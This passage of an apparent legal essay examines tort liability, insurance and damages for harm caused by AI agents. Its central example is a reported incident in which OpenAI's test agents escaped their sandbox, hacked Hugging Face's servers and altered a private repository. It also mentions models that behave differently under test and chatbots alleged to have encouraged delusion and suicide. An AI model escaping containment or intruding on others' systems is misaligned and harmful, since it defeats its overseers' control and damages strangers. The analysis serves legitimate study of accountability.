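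A developer can also find out more before deciding whether to pause or carry on. Suppose it thinks the true chance of an escape is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 15 per cent. Carrying on has an expected cost of $16 million and pausing costs $10 million, so pausing is the better of the two. Suppose also that the developer could learn the true figure for $500,000 by freezing the run for a day and reading the logs. Half the time it would find the lower figure and carry on, with an expected loss of $2 million, and otherwise it would pause. Checking first therefore has an expected cost of $6.5 million, including the investigation, which is less than either alternative. When *P* is uncertain, the clearest breach is often the failure to investigate a warning when doing so would be cheap.

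Hindsight also distorts the calculation. A jury that knows the agents escaped will find it hard to believe that a 2 per cent estimate of the chance was reasonable. The developer has the best evidence of what it believed at the time, which gives it a reason not to write its estimates down. Ramakrishnan worries that liability of any kind discourages developers from investigating dangers that only they can understand. Courts can limit the problem by asking what the developer should have known as well as what it knew, but it is difficult to prove what a test that nobody ran would have found.

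### Proving carelessness from the accident itself

Few victims will have as much evidence as OpenAI published about the July attack. An American claimant can demand internal documents during a lawsuit but still needs an expert to interpret them. Ramakrishnan notes that many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them or depend on those companies for access.

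Courts sometimes infer negligence from the accident itself. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. The court did not require him to show what the people inside had done wrong, because barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless someone is careless. Ramakrishnan proposes a similar rule for AI. A jury could find a developer negligent without further proof if its model did something that would be a serious crime or deliberate wrong if done by a person. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful.

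One objection is that claimants would have less reason to look for embarrassing documents, and bad publicity often deters companies more than damages do. Ramakrishnan replies that they still would, since juries award more against a company that behaved outrageously. A more serious objection is that an agent can escape despite excellent precautions. That is a reason to let the developer rebut the inference, but not to put the whole burden of proof on a victim who has never seen the sandbox. Where the developer holds all the logs, the stronger version of the rule seems fair.

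### Foreseeability and the claim that the agent acted alone

Courts ask whether the developer could have foreseen the kind of harm that happened, and two cases show how they apply this test. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship spilled oil in Sydney harbour, and the oil caught fire and damaged a wharf. The shipowner was not liable for the fire because it could have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf but not that the oil would burn on water. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps around an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in and was burned when the vapour exploded. The employer was liable because it was foreseeable that a child might be burned by a lamp, even though the explosion was not.

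In the July case, OpenAI would argue that it foresaw trouble on its own network, as the shipowner foresaw fouled timber, but that an attack on another company was a different kind of harm. Hugging Face would reply that unauthorised access to computers is one kind of harm, wherever the computers are, and that the particular flaws the agents used don't matter, just as the exact way the lamp exploded didn't matter. Hugging Face has the stronger argument, because agents had been reaching the internet since May and a team at OpenAI had noticed.

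California's Assembly Bill 316, now law, bars developers from defending themselves by blaming the AI's autonomy. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) quotes the bill's sponsor calling it a "simple but powerful guardrail". The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted", which is more accurate because the California Civil Code leaves the developer's other defences open.

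Defendants are barred from arguing that the agent itself decided to act as it did, but they can still argue that nobody could have foreseen its decision. The more autonomous the agent, the more plausible that second argument becomes, and judges will have to stop defendants from presenting the barred argument as one about foreseeability. The ban applies only to those who developed, modified or used the AI, so it would cover an outside testing firm that ran the agent, but perhaps not the maker of the software through which the agent escaped.

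England has no equivalent provision. Penningtons Manches Cooper concludes from the Taskforce's analysis that autonomy "does not create a liability vacuum". The Taskforce itself was less confident about agents. According to A&O Shearman, it thinks courts may find it hard to hold AI providers liable as systems become more autonomous, unless the law develops. One speaker at the launch, quoted by the Law Gazette, acknowledged a possible gap in liability where it was reasonable to use an AI system but the system still caused harm.

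### Causation

To succeed in negligence, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI's carelessness caused the attack by its agents. It would be hard to base a claim on the advice of 27 June, when on-call staff saw no need to stop a run, even though this looks like OpenAI's worst mistake. That run was over before the attack, which came from agents that OpenAI started after 7 July. Hugging Face would have to argue that a halt in June would have led someone to discover the message board and its significance.

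The decision to resume the runs on 7 July is a much better basis for a claim, because the attack would not have happened without them. OpenAI could say that a careful developer would also have resumed after blocking the known route, as OpenAI did, and that the agents would still have found another way out. Hugging Face would answer that after an escape like the one in June, a careful developer would have removed every route to the internet.

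The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks this requirement will defeat many claims. A victim may be able to prove that a developer skipped a safety test, but not that the test would have revealed the fault. Ramakrishnan replies that American judges often relax the standard when a defendant was plainly negligent. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a captain did not turn back to search for a crewman last seen more than five hours before anyone missed him. Nobody could show that a search would have saved the man, yet the appeals court held the shipowner liable in full.

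Herbosch suggests borrowing a rule from medical malpractice law that compensates victims for a lost chance of avoiding harm. Suppose an intrusion costs a company $5 million and proper care would have had a 40 per cent chance of preventing it. Under the ordinary rule, the company gets nothing because care would not have prevented the loss more likely than not. Under Herbosch's rule, it gets 40 per cent of the loss, or $2 million. If the chance was 60 per cent, the company gets the full $5 million under the ordinary rule and $3 million under Herbosch's. Developers would then pay roughly in proportion to the harm their carelessness causes, but courts would have to estimate the chance that care would have prevented the loss, which may be impossible.

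English courts also have ways to deal with missing evidence. The Taskforce suggests that a court may draw inferences against a defendant that failed to keep records. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) reports that the Taskforce also sees no objection in principle to holding a defendant liable for a material contribution to the damage. The House of Lords went further in *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), where workers had breathed asbestos dust under several employers and could not show whose dust had made them ill. It allowed them to recover damages from employers who had materially increased the risk. A company whose files vanished in a week when two developers' agents were on its servers would have the same difficulty proving which agent was responsible, but the courts have not extended *Fairchild* beyond personal injury.

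### When another person's act comes in between

A developer may accept that it was careless but argue that someone else's choice was the real cause of the harm. That choice can be a thief's, a user's or a victim's, but not the agent's, because the agent is not a legal person.

A person who makes a stranger's crime possible can still be liable for the harm. After anthrax sent by post killed a newspaper employee in Florida in 2001, the state's supreme court held in *United States v. Stevens* (2008) that a laboratory holding anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and misuse. Ramakrishnan applies this principle to a developer that lets someone steal a dangerous model's weights. Security is meant to prevent theft, so it would be odd if a theft excused the developer's poor security.

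Holding a developer liable is harder when someone who obtained the model lawfully misuses it. The Taskforce considers it "not impossible" that a developer could be liable for creating a source of danger if it builds a system without suitable safeguards and knows what harm misuse could cause. It expects such cases to be rare and compares the developer to a knife manufacturer, which also knows that some customers are violent. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because one model can do far more damage than one knife. The comparison is also imperfect for open weights, because a developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, which a knife manufacturer cannot do with a knife, and knows that publishing the weights lets anyone undo that training.

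Some claims concern users who were not acting rationally. In *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, filed in December 2025, the claimant alleges that ChatGPT confirmed a man's delusion that his mother was conspiring against him, and that he then killed her. OpenAI can argue that he chose to kill her, but the claimant can reply that encouraging a delusion is dangerous because of what a deluded person may do.

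A victim's own carelessness normally reduces the damages it can recover but does not defeat its claim. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used flaws the company did not know it had, and not knowing about a flaw is not careless in itself. Some Hugging Face users had carelessly left credentials in public view, but people do this so often that any developer should expect an escaped agent to find exposed credentials.

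### Purely financial loss

Even a claimant that wins on every issue discussed so far may recover little, because negligence law mainly protects people's bodies and property. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors cut the power cable to an English factory. The factory recovered £368 for metal spoiled in its furnace and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal. It recovered nothing for the £1,767 of profit it lost on other batches that it could not melt while the power was off. The American rule is similar. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock damaged a steamboat's propeller, and the people who had hired the boat lost the use of it. The Supreme Court denied them damages because they did not own the boat.

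Judges limit these claims because financial loss spreads easily. If Hugging Face had gone offline for a week, many thousands of businesses might have lost money, and no developer could pay them all or insure itself against their claims. But the limit also affects the company that the agents broke into. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee sent mass emails to Intel's staff over the company's objections. California's supreme court held that he had not wrongfully interfered with Intel's computers, because they still worked, even though staff spent time reading and blocking the messages.

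Ramakrishnan gives an example very close to the July attack, in which a model repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging anything, and the company spends heavily on investigating the threat and protecting itself. He says tort law offers the company no remedy. Hugging Face is in a somewhat better position because agents took full control of at least one of its machines and altered a private repository, so it could argue that its rebuilding costs were for repairing damaged property. Its chance of recovering the fees of its forensic specialists is more doubtful, and any customers who lost business would probably get nothing.

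Hugging Face might also have a claim in contract. OpenAI was its customer, and if the terms OpenAI had accepted forbade unauthorised access, Hugging Face could sue for breach even if its loss was purely financial. Most victims will not have such a contract with the developer.

Ramakrishnan would fill the gap by giving developers a duty to take care not to create agents that do what would be a serious wrong or a crime if a person did it. He relies partly on *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let a claim proceed against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded outsiders, even though their loss was purely financial. The bank allegedly knew or should have known from the employee's past behaviour that he might commit fraud. A developer that has already caught its agents breaking into computers is in a similar position. This duty would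 extend to the company that was hacked, but not to everyone who depends on that company.

Until courts accept something like it, two victims of the same careless test may have very different rights. If escaped agents disable a hospital's monitors and a patient dies, the patient's family can sue under the ordinary rules, but a company that spends $5 million making sure the same agents have left its network may be unable to recover any of that money.

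### Defective products

Product liability compensates people for injuries or property damage caused by defective products. American law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in one item, such as a cracked bottle. A design defect affects every item of that kind. The third kind is a failure to warn of a danger. Herbosch notes that most harmful AI outputs come from training, so courts will usually treat them as design defects. In practice, courts then often have to ask, as they do in negligence cases, what the developer could reasonably have done.

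The claimant may still benefit from a shift in the burden of proof. Under one of California's standard jury instructions, a claimant who shows that the product's design was a substantial factor in causing the harm wins unless the manufacturer proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Some courts ask instead whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Warnings mainly help the people who read them. The owner of a server that an agent attacks has never seen the developer's instructions, though a good warning might have led the deployer to give the agent fewer permissions.

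The word "design" fits AI models awkwardly. A developer who instructs a chatbot to please its users whatever the consequences has made a design choice, but most of a model's behaviour comes out of training without anyone choosing it. Ramakrishnan thinks a jury could then lose sight of the main question of how well the company tested and supervised the model. If the fault lay with staff who missed an alert, changing the model's design would not have been the remedy.

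Courts have also not settled whether software is a product. In 2025, a Missouri appeal court held that Lyft's ride-hailing app is one. In litigation over social media, a federal court in California treated some platform features as products, while a state court there held that the platforms were not products but let negligence claims continue.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* produced the first ruling on a modern chatbot. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to characters on the Character.AI app, took his own life. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida largely refused to dismiss the case and held that the app was a product for the purposes of claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the case and four similar ones, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. The ruling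 was a trial judge's preliminary decision and does not bind other courts.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicide. They also allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to a week to launch a model a day before a Google release. In its answer, filed that November, OpenAI contends that the son already suffered from mental illness. Ramakrishnan cites no later filing in the case and reports no ruling on whether ChatGPT was defective or OpenAI negligent. The allegation about hurried testing shows why claimants plead negligence even when they can sue over a defective product, since evidence that a company ignored its own safety staff may persuade a jury more than a technical debate about design.

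None of this would help Hugging Face, because American product liability applies to those who sell or otherwise distribute a product, and OpenAI had not distributed its internal model to anyone. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, but the copies that took part in the attack were OpenAI's own, running with reduced safeguards. Ramakrishnan lists other cases that fall outside the rules for the same reason, including stolen weights and open weights published without a commercial motive.

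### The European directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who publishes model weights is exempt, but a company that publishes them to attract business may not be.

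A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's ability to keep learning after release and its cybersecurity. The manufacturer remains responsible for updates under its control. If a missing safety update caused a defect, the manufacturer cannot avoid liability just because the defect appeared after the sale.

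The directive helps claimants mainly with evidence. Someone who shows that a claim is plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm in question, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect or a causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. Many claims about opaque models will depend on these presumptions, any of which the manufacturer may rebut.

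The directive allows compensation only for death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property other than the defective product itself; and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes data used for professional purposes and property used exclusively for such purposes. Only natural persons and those who take over their rights, such as insurers, can claim.

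Suppose a family buys an AI agent to tidy its computer, and the agent deletes ten years of photographs. The family can claim the cost of recovering them without proving that the developer was careless. In England, the family would probably have to prove negligence or rely on its contract, because the Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally covers AI only as part of a physical product. In 2025, the Law Commission announced a review of that limit.

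Suppose an unreleased model hacks a company in Paris. The company is not a natural person, its servers and data are for professional use, and the developer had not put the model on the market. Internal testing could arguably count as putting the model into service, but only if, at the least, it took place in the EU. Each of these reasons alone defeats a product liability claim. Changing the rule about release would therefore not be enough, and the company would have to rely on the national law of negligence or its equivalent.

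### Dividing fault among several firms

Many intrusions will involve more than one careless firm. Courts have long divided responsibility for industrial accidents, as in the ruling on the Deepwater Horizon disaster. In April 2010 a blowout at BP's well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed the drilling rig, killed 11 people and caused an enormous oil spill. BP had planned and directed the work, Transocean owned the rig and supplied most of its crew, and Halliburton had cemented the well.

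In September 2014 Judge Carl Barbier examined what each company had done wrong, how far it had contributed to the blowout and how serious its fault was. BP had made a series of risky decisions that saved time or money, and its staff had misread a pressure test that should have stopped the job. The judge found BP grossly negligent and assigned it 67 per cent of the fault. He found Transocean and Halliburton negligent and assigned them 30 per cent and 3 per cent. He reached these percentages by judgement rather than by formula, but he based them on detailed findings about who knew what and who could have stopped the work.

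The same method would suit a test that a developer contracts out. Suppose a testing firm leaves a network connection open, an agent reaches that connection through a flaw in a supplier's software, and a stranger suffers $20 million in losses that the law compensates. The developer chose a model with hacking skills, removed its safeguards and never checked the sandbox. The testing firm failed at its main job. The supplier had known about the flaw for months without fixing it. A judge might assign 55 per cent of the fault to the developer, 35 per cent to the testing firm and 10 per cent to the supplier, so they would owe $11 million, $7 million and $2 million respectively. If the supplier had not known about the flaw, its share might be zero.

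The amount the victim receives also depends on whether liability is joint and several. If it is, the victim can collect the whole sum from any liable firm, which must then recover the others' shares from them. If the testing firm has only $1 million, the developer pays $17 million and the victim loses nothing. If each firm owes only its own share, the victim loses the $6 million that the testing firm cannot pay. English law applies joint and several liability, and the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 governs claims between the firms. The rule varies among American states.

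Contracts can move the cost again. BP had agreed to protect Transocean and Halliburton against certain pollution claims, and Judge Barbier enforced those promises. A testing firm could ask a developer for similar protection. Such an agreement would not reduce what the victim can claim, but it would weaken the firm's reason to check its network settings.

In the July case there was no testing firm to share the fault, and OpenAI ran the flawed software on its own machines. JFrog could argue that it never offered Artifactory as a barrier against AI models trained to hack, and that it first heard of the flaw on 6 July, five days before the break-in. Unless more evidence emerges about what JFrog or Hugging Face knew, a court that found negligence would probably assign nearly all the fault to OpenAI.

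## Liability without fault, and harm too large to pay for

A judge can divide fault among several firms only if at least one of them was careless. If a developer takes every sensible precaution and its agent still destroys a stranger's files through a flaw nobody foresaw, a negligence claim fails and the stranger bears the loss. Strict liability would make the developer pay anyway. Common-law courts have long applied it to a few dangerous things and activities, and lawyers now disagree about whether it should cover AI agents.

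### Dangerous things that escape

In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a Lancashire mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts under the site but did not seal them properly, and when the reservoir filled, water burst through and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had not been careless himself, but the House of Lords held him liable. Under the rule in that case, someone who makes an unusual use of land by keeping something there that is likely to do harm if it escapes must pay for the damage its escape causes.

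English judges have since narrowed the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher*, so it may not cover a model with hacking skills in a sandbox, even though such a model resembles water behind a dam. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), the Lords required the kind of damage to be foreseeable, and in *Transco v Stockport* (2003) they confined the rule to damage to land and interests in land. Hugging Face lost staff time and control of its machines, neither of which is land. The Court of Appeal added in *Gore v Stannard* (2012) that the dangerous thing itself must escape. As far as the published accounts show, the weights of OpenAI's model never left OpenAI's servers in July and only the agents' commands and code crossed the boundary, so a court might not accept that the model itself had escaped.

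### The unlocked tiger's cage

*Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) quotes Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti. Nelson argues that a tiger's owner who leaves its cage unlocked is responsible for what it does, because they knew what it could do, even if they never wanted it to. He stops short of calling AI models tigers, but thinks this is "probably a decent framework".

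Leaving a tiger's cage unlocked is careless, so Nelson's example is about negligence. The law on wild animals is stricter, because the owner pays even if the lock was excellent. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog frightened a trained elephant, which knocked over a booth and injured the woman inside. The judge accepted that this elephant was no more dangerous than a cow, but held the circus liable because elephants as a species are dangerous.

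With domestic animals, the traditional rule is that the owner is strictly liable only if they knew that the particular animal had a dangerous tendency. This rule suits AI agents better than the one for wild animals, because a court would not have to decide whether all AI models are inherently dangerous. By early July, OpenAI's responders knew that agents in its tests had seized control of an internal server. If the law treated the model behind those agents like a dog known to bite, OpenAI would have been liable for any later attack, even if it had made good repairs. A developer whose models had never tried to leave a sandbox would still be liable only for carelessness.

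As in negligence, judges would have to count what the developer should have known, so that it could not avoid liability by failing to investigate. They would also have to decide whether a developer's knowledge of a model's dangers carries over to a retrained version.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts impose strict liability on activities such as blasting. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, lists six factors for identifying them:

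- a high degree of risk of some harm to people, land or belongings;
- the likelihood that the harm will be great;
- the inability to eliminate the risk by taking reasonable care;
- the extent to which the activity is uncommon;
- how unsuitable the place is for the activity;
- the extent to which the danger outweighs the activity's value to the community.

The third *Restatement* reduces these to two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use.

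Few people test a frontier model's hacking skills, although many use AI models, and the harm from a test could be great. Whether the location is suitable hardly matters if the computer can reach every other computer on the internet. Most of the argument would be about whether reasonable care can prevent the harm. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago, and the railway company wanted the manufacturer to pay for the clean-up without proof of fault. The appeals court refused because tank cars do not usually leak if people look after them, and negligence law was enough to make people do so.

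A developer could make the same argument about sandboxes. It would be awkward for OpenAI's lawyers, who would have to say that proper care would have prevented the July attack. But a developer whose precautions were good would have trouble making the argument at all. If agents still escape from a well-built sandbox, care does not eliminate the risk, and that is exactly when the claimant needs strict liability. The third *Restatement* also requires a risk of physical harm, which would probably exclude a test whose worst likely result is an expensive clean-up.

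Law professor Gabriel Weil, who doubts that victims can prove causation in negligence, wants judges or legislators to treat training and deploying advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous activities. His argument is stronger for a model that could shut down a power grid than for a customer-service chatbot, though the two may run on much the same technology. Any workable rule would therefore have to depend on what a model can do.

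### Answering for an agent as for an employee

An employer must pay for the wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, however carefully it chose and supervised them. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) cites a proposal by the legal scholar Anat Lior to apply this rule to AI systems as they become more autonomous.

Courts have sometimes held employers liable for very odd behaviour by their employees. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a sailor came back drunk to a Coast Guard ship in a floating dry dock and, for no clear reason, turned wheels on the dock wall that controlled the flooding valves. Water came in, and the ship slid off its blocks and hit the wall. The appeals court held the government liable because keeping a crew beside someone else's dock carries a risk that one of them will damage it. By the same reasoning, a company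 that runs thousands of persistent agents should expect some of them to misbehave and treat the damage as a cost of business.

Employers are usually not liable for harm an employee causes while on what an English judge in 1834 called "a frolic of his own". OpenAI would struggle to describe the July attack that way, since the agents were trying to do well on the test OpenAI had set.

Vicarious liability is hard to apply to an AI agent because it makes an employer answer for a wrong committed by another legal person, and an agent is not a legal person. A court would have to ask whether the agent's conduct would have been wrongful if a human employee had done it. If judges accepted that step, vicarious liability would probably be the best fit of the four doctrines. They would not have to declare the whole technology dangerous, and the developer would have to pay even when the flaw was unimaginable,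 because an employee who broke into a stranger's files would have done wrong whether or not the employer could have stopped him.

### Why make a careful developer pay

The economic case for strict liability starts from the precautions that courts cannot identify. In a negligence claim, the victim has to name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Suppose $5 million of research into a safer way of training agents would prevent $20 million of expected harm to strangers. No expert can testify that a reasonable developer would have made the discovery, because nobody has made it yet, so a developer that skips the research saves $5 million under negligence law. Strict liability would make the developer pay for the harm, which it expects to be $20 million without the research, so it would save money by funding the research.

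Strict liability also affects how much risky work a developer does. Suppose each hacking test is worth $800,000 to the developer but carries $1 million of expected harm, even with every reasonable precaution. Under negligence, a developer that takes those precautions owes nothing, so it will run every such test. Under strict liability, it must pay for the harm, so it will run only tests worth more than $1 million to it. A court applying the Hand formula could in theory find a particular test unreasonable, but judges rarely ask whether a company should have done less of something it did carefully.

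Another argument, which Trout traces to the legal scholar George Fletcher, is based on fairness. On Fletcher's view, someone who exposes others to much more danger than they expose him to should pay for the harm even if he was careful. Drivers impose roughly the same risk on one another, so it is reasonable for each to pay only when at fault. Hugging Face, however, imposed no risk on OpenAI comparable to the risk OpenAI imposed on it.

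### The judgment-proof problem

All this assumes that the developer can pay. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) what happens when it cannot. Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, so that the expected loss is $1 billion. A developer worth $100 billion can lose no more than $100 billion, whatever a court awards, so it faces an expected loss of only $100 million. In general, if *p* is the probability of the harm, *H* its size and *A* the developer's assets, the developer's expected payment is

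*p* × min(*H*, *A*)

For society, a $300 million precaution that would remove the danger is well worth taking, but the developer saves money by leaving it out.

The figure of $100 billion is realistic. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 June 2026, according to the share-offering filing quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Investors value the company at far more, but mostly because of profits they expect later, and much of that value would vanish after a disaster. Victims would also have to share what was left with other creditors, and Anthropic has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years.

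Shavell found that a shortage of assets can weaken strict liability more than negligence. Suppose a precaution costs $150 million and would cut the chance of the same disaster from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. Under strict liability, the precaution lowers the developer's expected payment from $200 million to $100 million, which is less than it costs, so the developer does not take it. Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing. It saves the full $200 million, so it takes the precaution. Negligence has this advantage only if a court would notice that the precaution was missing and the precaution costs no more than $200 million. Even so, anyone who proposes strict liability for catastrophes needs to explain how the damages would be funded.

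### Punitive damages for risks that did not materialise

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. A system that could cause a catastrophe may well cause a smaller accident first. The court would then order the developer to compensate the victim and also to pay punitive damages. These go beyond the victim's loss and normally punish outrageous conduct, but here they would reflect the risk of a disaster that the developer could never have paid for.

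In the example, $900 million of the $1 billion expected loss falls on other people. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the same system will cause a smaller case that a court can compensate. Dividing $900 million by 10 per cent gives punitive damages of $9 billion. The developer now expects to pay $900 million in punitive damages (a tenth of $9 billion) on top of the $100 million it already faced. That adds up to the full $1 billion, so it will take the $300 million precaution. If *q* is the chance of the smaller case, the award is

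*p* × (*H* − *A*) / *q*

The method also works only if the developer can pay this award. If the chance of a smaller case were only 0.5 per cent, the award would have to be $180 billion, which the developer could not pay. With these figures, the method fails once the chance drops below 0.9 per cent.

### Whether courts could do it

Nobody knows the probability of catastrophe, and experts' estimates differ by more than a factor of 100. In the example, the award should be $900 million if the chance is 1 in 10,000 and $90 billion if it is 1 in 100. Weil's supporters can reply that a court that awards nothing has also estimated the risk, at zero, and that this is probably the worst estimate available. That is a fair point about policy, but it is less persuasive when a jury has to choose a figure and a company has to pay it.

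American constitutional law is a more immediate obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. If the smaller case costs its victims $50 million, an award of $9 billion is 180 times the compensation. The Court also held in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people who are not parties to the case, and almost all of Weil's award is for the risk to such people. His best precedent is *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Court upheld a $10 million punitive award although the actual damage was $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm, but that potential harm was to the same victim. English judges award punitive damages in so few situations that Weil's proposal would need an Act of Parliament.

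Judges would also have to change the usual test for punitive damages. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, observe that these damages depend on whether a company knew of a danger and went ahead anyway, so the developers who warn most honestly create the most evidence against themselves. They expect companies' lawyers to press for less candour. Weil would award the damages whether or not the developer had behaved outrageously. That would reduce the incentive to be less candid but not remove it, because a candid internal estimate of *p* would still be the claimant's best evidence.

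There may also be no smaller case. A model that can tell a test from real use might cause no minor accidents before a major one, or the victims of a near-miss might not sue. Hugging Face's chief executive has said he has no plans to sue OpenAI, according to The Indian Express, although the chance of winning billions might persuade many victims to sue. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over its agents' attacks by the end of September.

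Finally, a developer might prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. A developer facing a possible $9 billion award would pay up to $900 million to make sure that its agents never broke into a company that might sue, even if a catastrophe remained just as likely. Weil's award works only when the same precautions reduce both dangers. The July intrusion is plausibly such a case, because stronger barriers around the agents would also make a much worse escape less likely.

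### The nuclear model

Nuclear power raised the same difficulty in the 1950s. American companies would not build reactors if one accident could ruin them, and insurers would not sell enough cover. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the act caps liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry.

The money now comes in two layers. The operator of a large reactor must buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute up to roughly $160 million for each of its reactors. The two layers total about $16 billion. Beyond that, operators owe nothing and Congress decides whether to help the victims. In a serious accident, the operator gives up most of its defences, so victims do not have to prove that it was careless.

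The scheme has never faced a very large claim. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Japan does not cap an operator's liability, but when the Fukushima disaster of 2011 led to claims of trillions of yen, the operator could not pay them alone and the state had to help. Compensation there has since reached several times the whole American pool.

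Trout wants a similar scheme for what he calls critical AI occurrences, events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. The law might identify them by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure or the kind of target, such as a power grid. The developer alone would be strictly liable, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance. It could still argue that the victim wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit it.

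Trout defends capping strict liability, even though a cap seems to defeat its purpose. He argues that a developer's assets already limit what it can pay, so a cap well above those assets, backed by insurance, would give victims more than they would get today. He also thinks that a cap much above $200 billion would lead developers to do less but not to be more careful. In the example, though, a $200 billion cap covers only $200 million of the $1 billion expected loss, which is twice what the developer faced without it. Trout wants the government to cover the rest as insurer of last resort. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, asks why taxpayers should underwrite a private technology unless it clearly provides a public good, as vaccination does. The victims may also live in another country, whose taxpayers had no say in the technology.

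Exclusive liability helps victims, who know whom to sue, and insurers, who do not have to cover five companies for the same accident. But it excuses everyone else, including a testing contractor whose mistake let the agent out. The developer would have to use its contract with the contractor to restore the contractor's reason to be careful.

The nuclear pool also has far more members than an AI pool could have. The operators of roughly 95 reactors share the cost of an American accident. If five AI developers shared a $200 billion cap, each would owe $40 billion for one developer's mistake, and the disaster would probably have just lowered the value of all five companies.

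### When insurance makes a developer safer

An insured company has less reason to be careful, because the insurer will pay for the harm. Economists call this moral hazard. The insurer can counter it by inspecting the company, charging it more if it is reckless, making it bear part of each loss, or refusing to cover it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

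His answer depends partly on how careless the company would have been without insurance. A manufacturer whose product injures customers loses sales, so it already has a reason to improve the product. Accidents that hurt strangers reduce sales less, so an insurer can add more to the company's incentive to prevent them. Trout also expects the most successful developers to be those that underestimate the risk most, because they invest while others hesitate. With insurance, even an overconfident founder has to pay a premium this year for a loss that is remote and uncertain.

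The insurer must also have a reason to make the effort. In a competitive market, an insurer that insists on expensive precautions may lose customers to one that does not, and its safety research helps its rivals as much as itself. Critics of the whole idea cite insurers that underpriced risks to win market share, or encouraged box-ticking. Trout therefore recommends a single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, owned by its policyholders. It would cover a few large developers, and only for catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. He would not let a developer meet the requirement by setting up its own insurer, because the money at risk would still be the developer's.

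His best evidence comes from nuclear power. One insurer, American Nuclear Insurers, has a monopoly on liability cover for American reactors and employs engineers to inspect them. Operators that belong to the industry's property insurance mutual must also join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares what it learns. In one case, when a utility did not act on the institute's warnings, the institute passed them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

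This shows that an industry body can discipline even powerful managers. But the institute could turn to a regulator with the power to shut a plant, and AI developers have no equivalent regulator. An AI insurer would also have to assess a new model every few months, whereas nuclear insurers can inspect a design that changes little for decades. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from wider use of AI insurance, though he states that it did not pay for his research.

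### What insurers cover now

Insurers have begun to withdraw some of the cover developers would need. Many American businesses carry general liability insurance, which pays when their work injures someone or damages property. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard clauses that insurers can now add to this insurance to exclude harm arising from generative AI. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third excludes only bodily injury and property damage connected with a company's products and completed work. A lawyer told Jergler that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the clauses.

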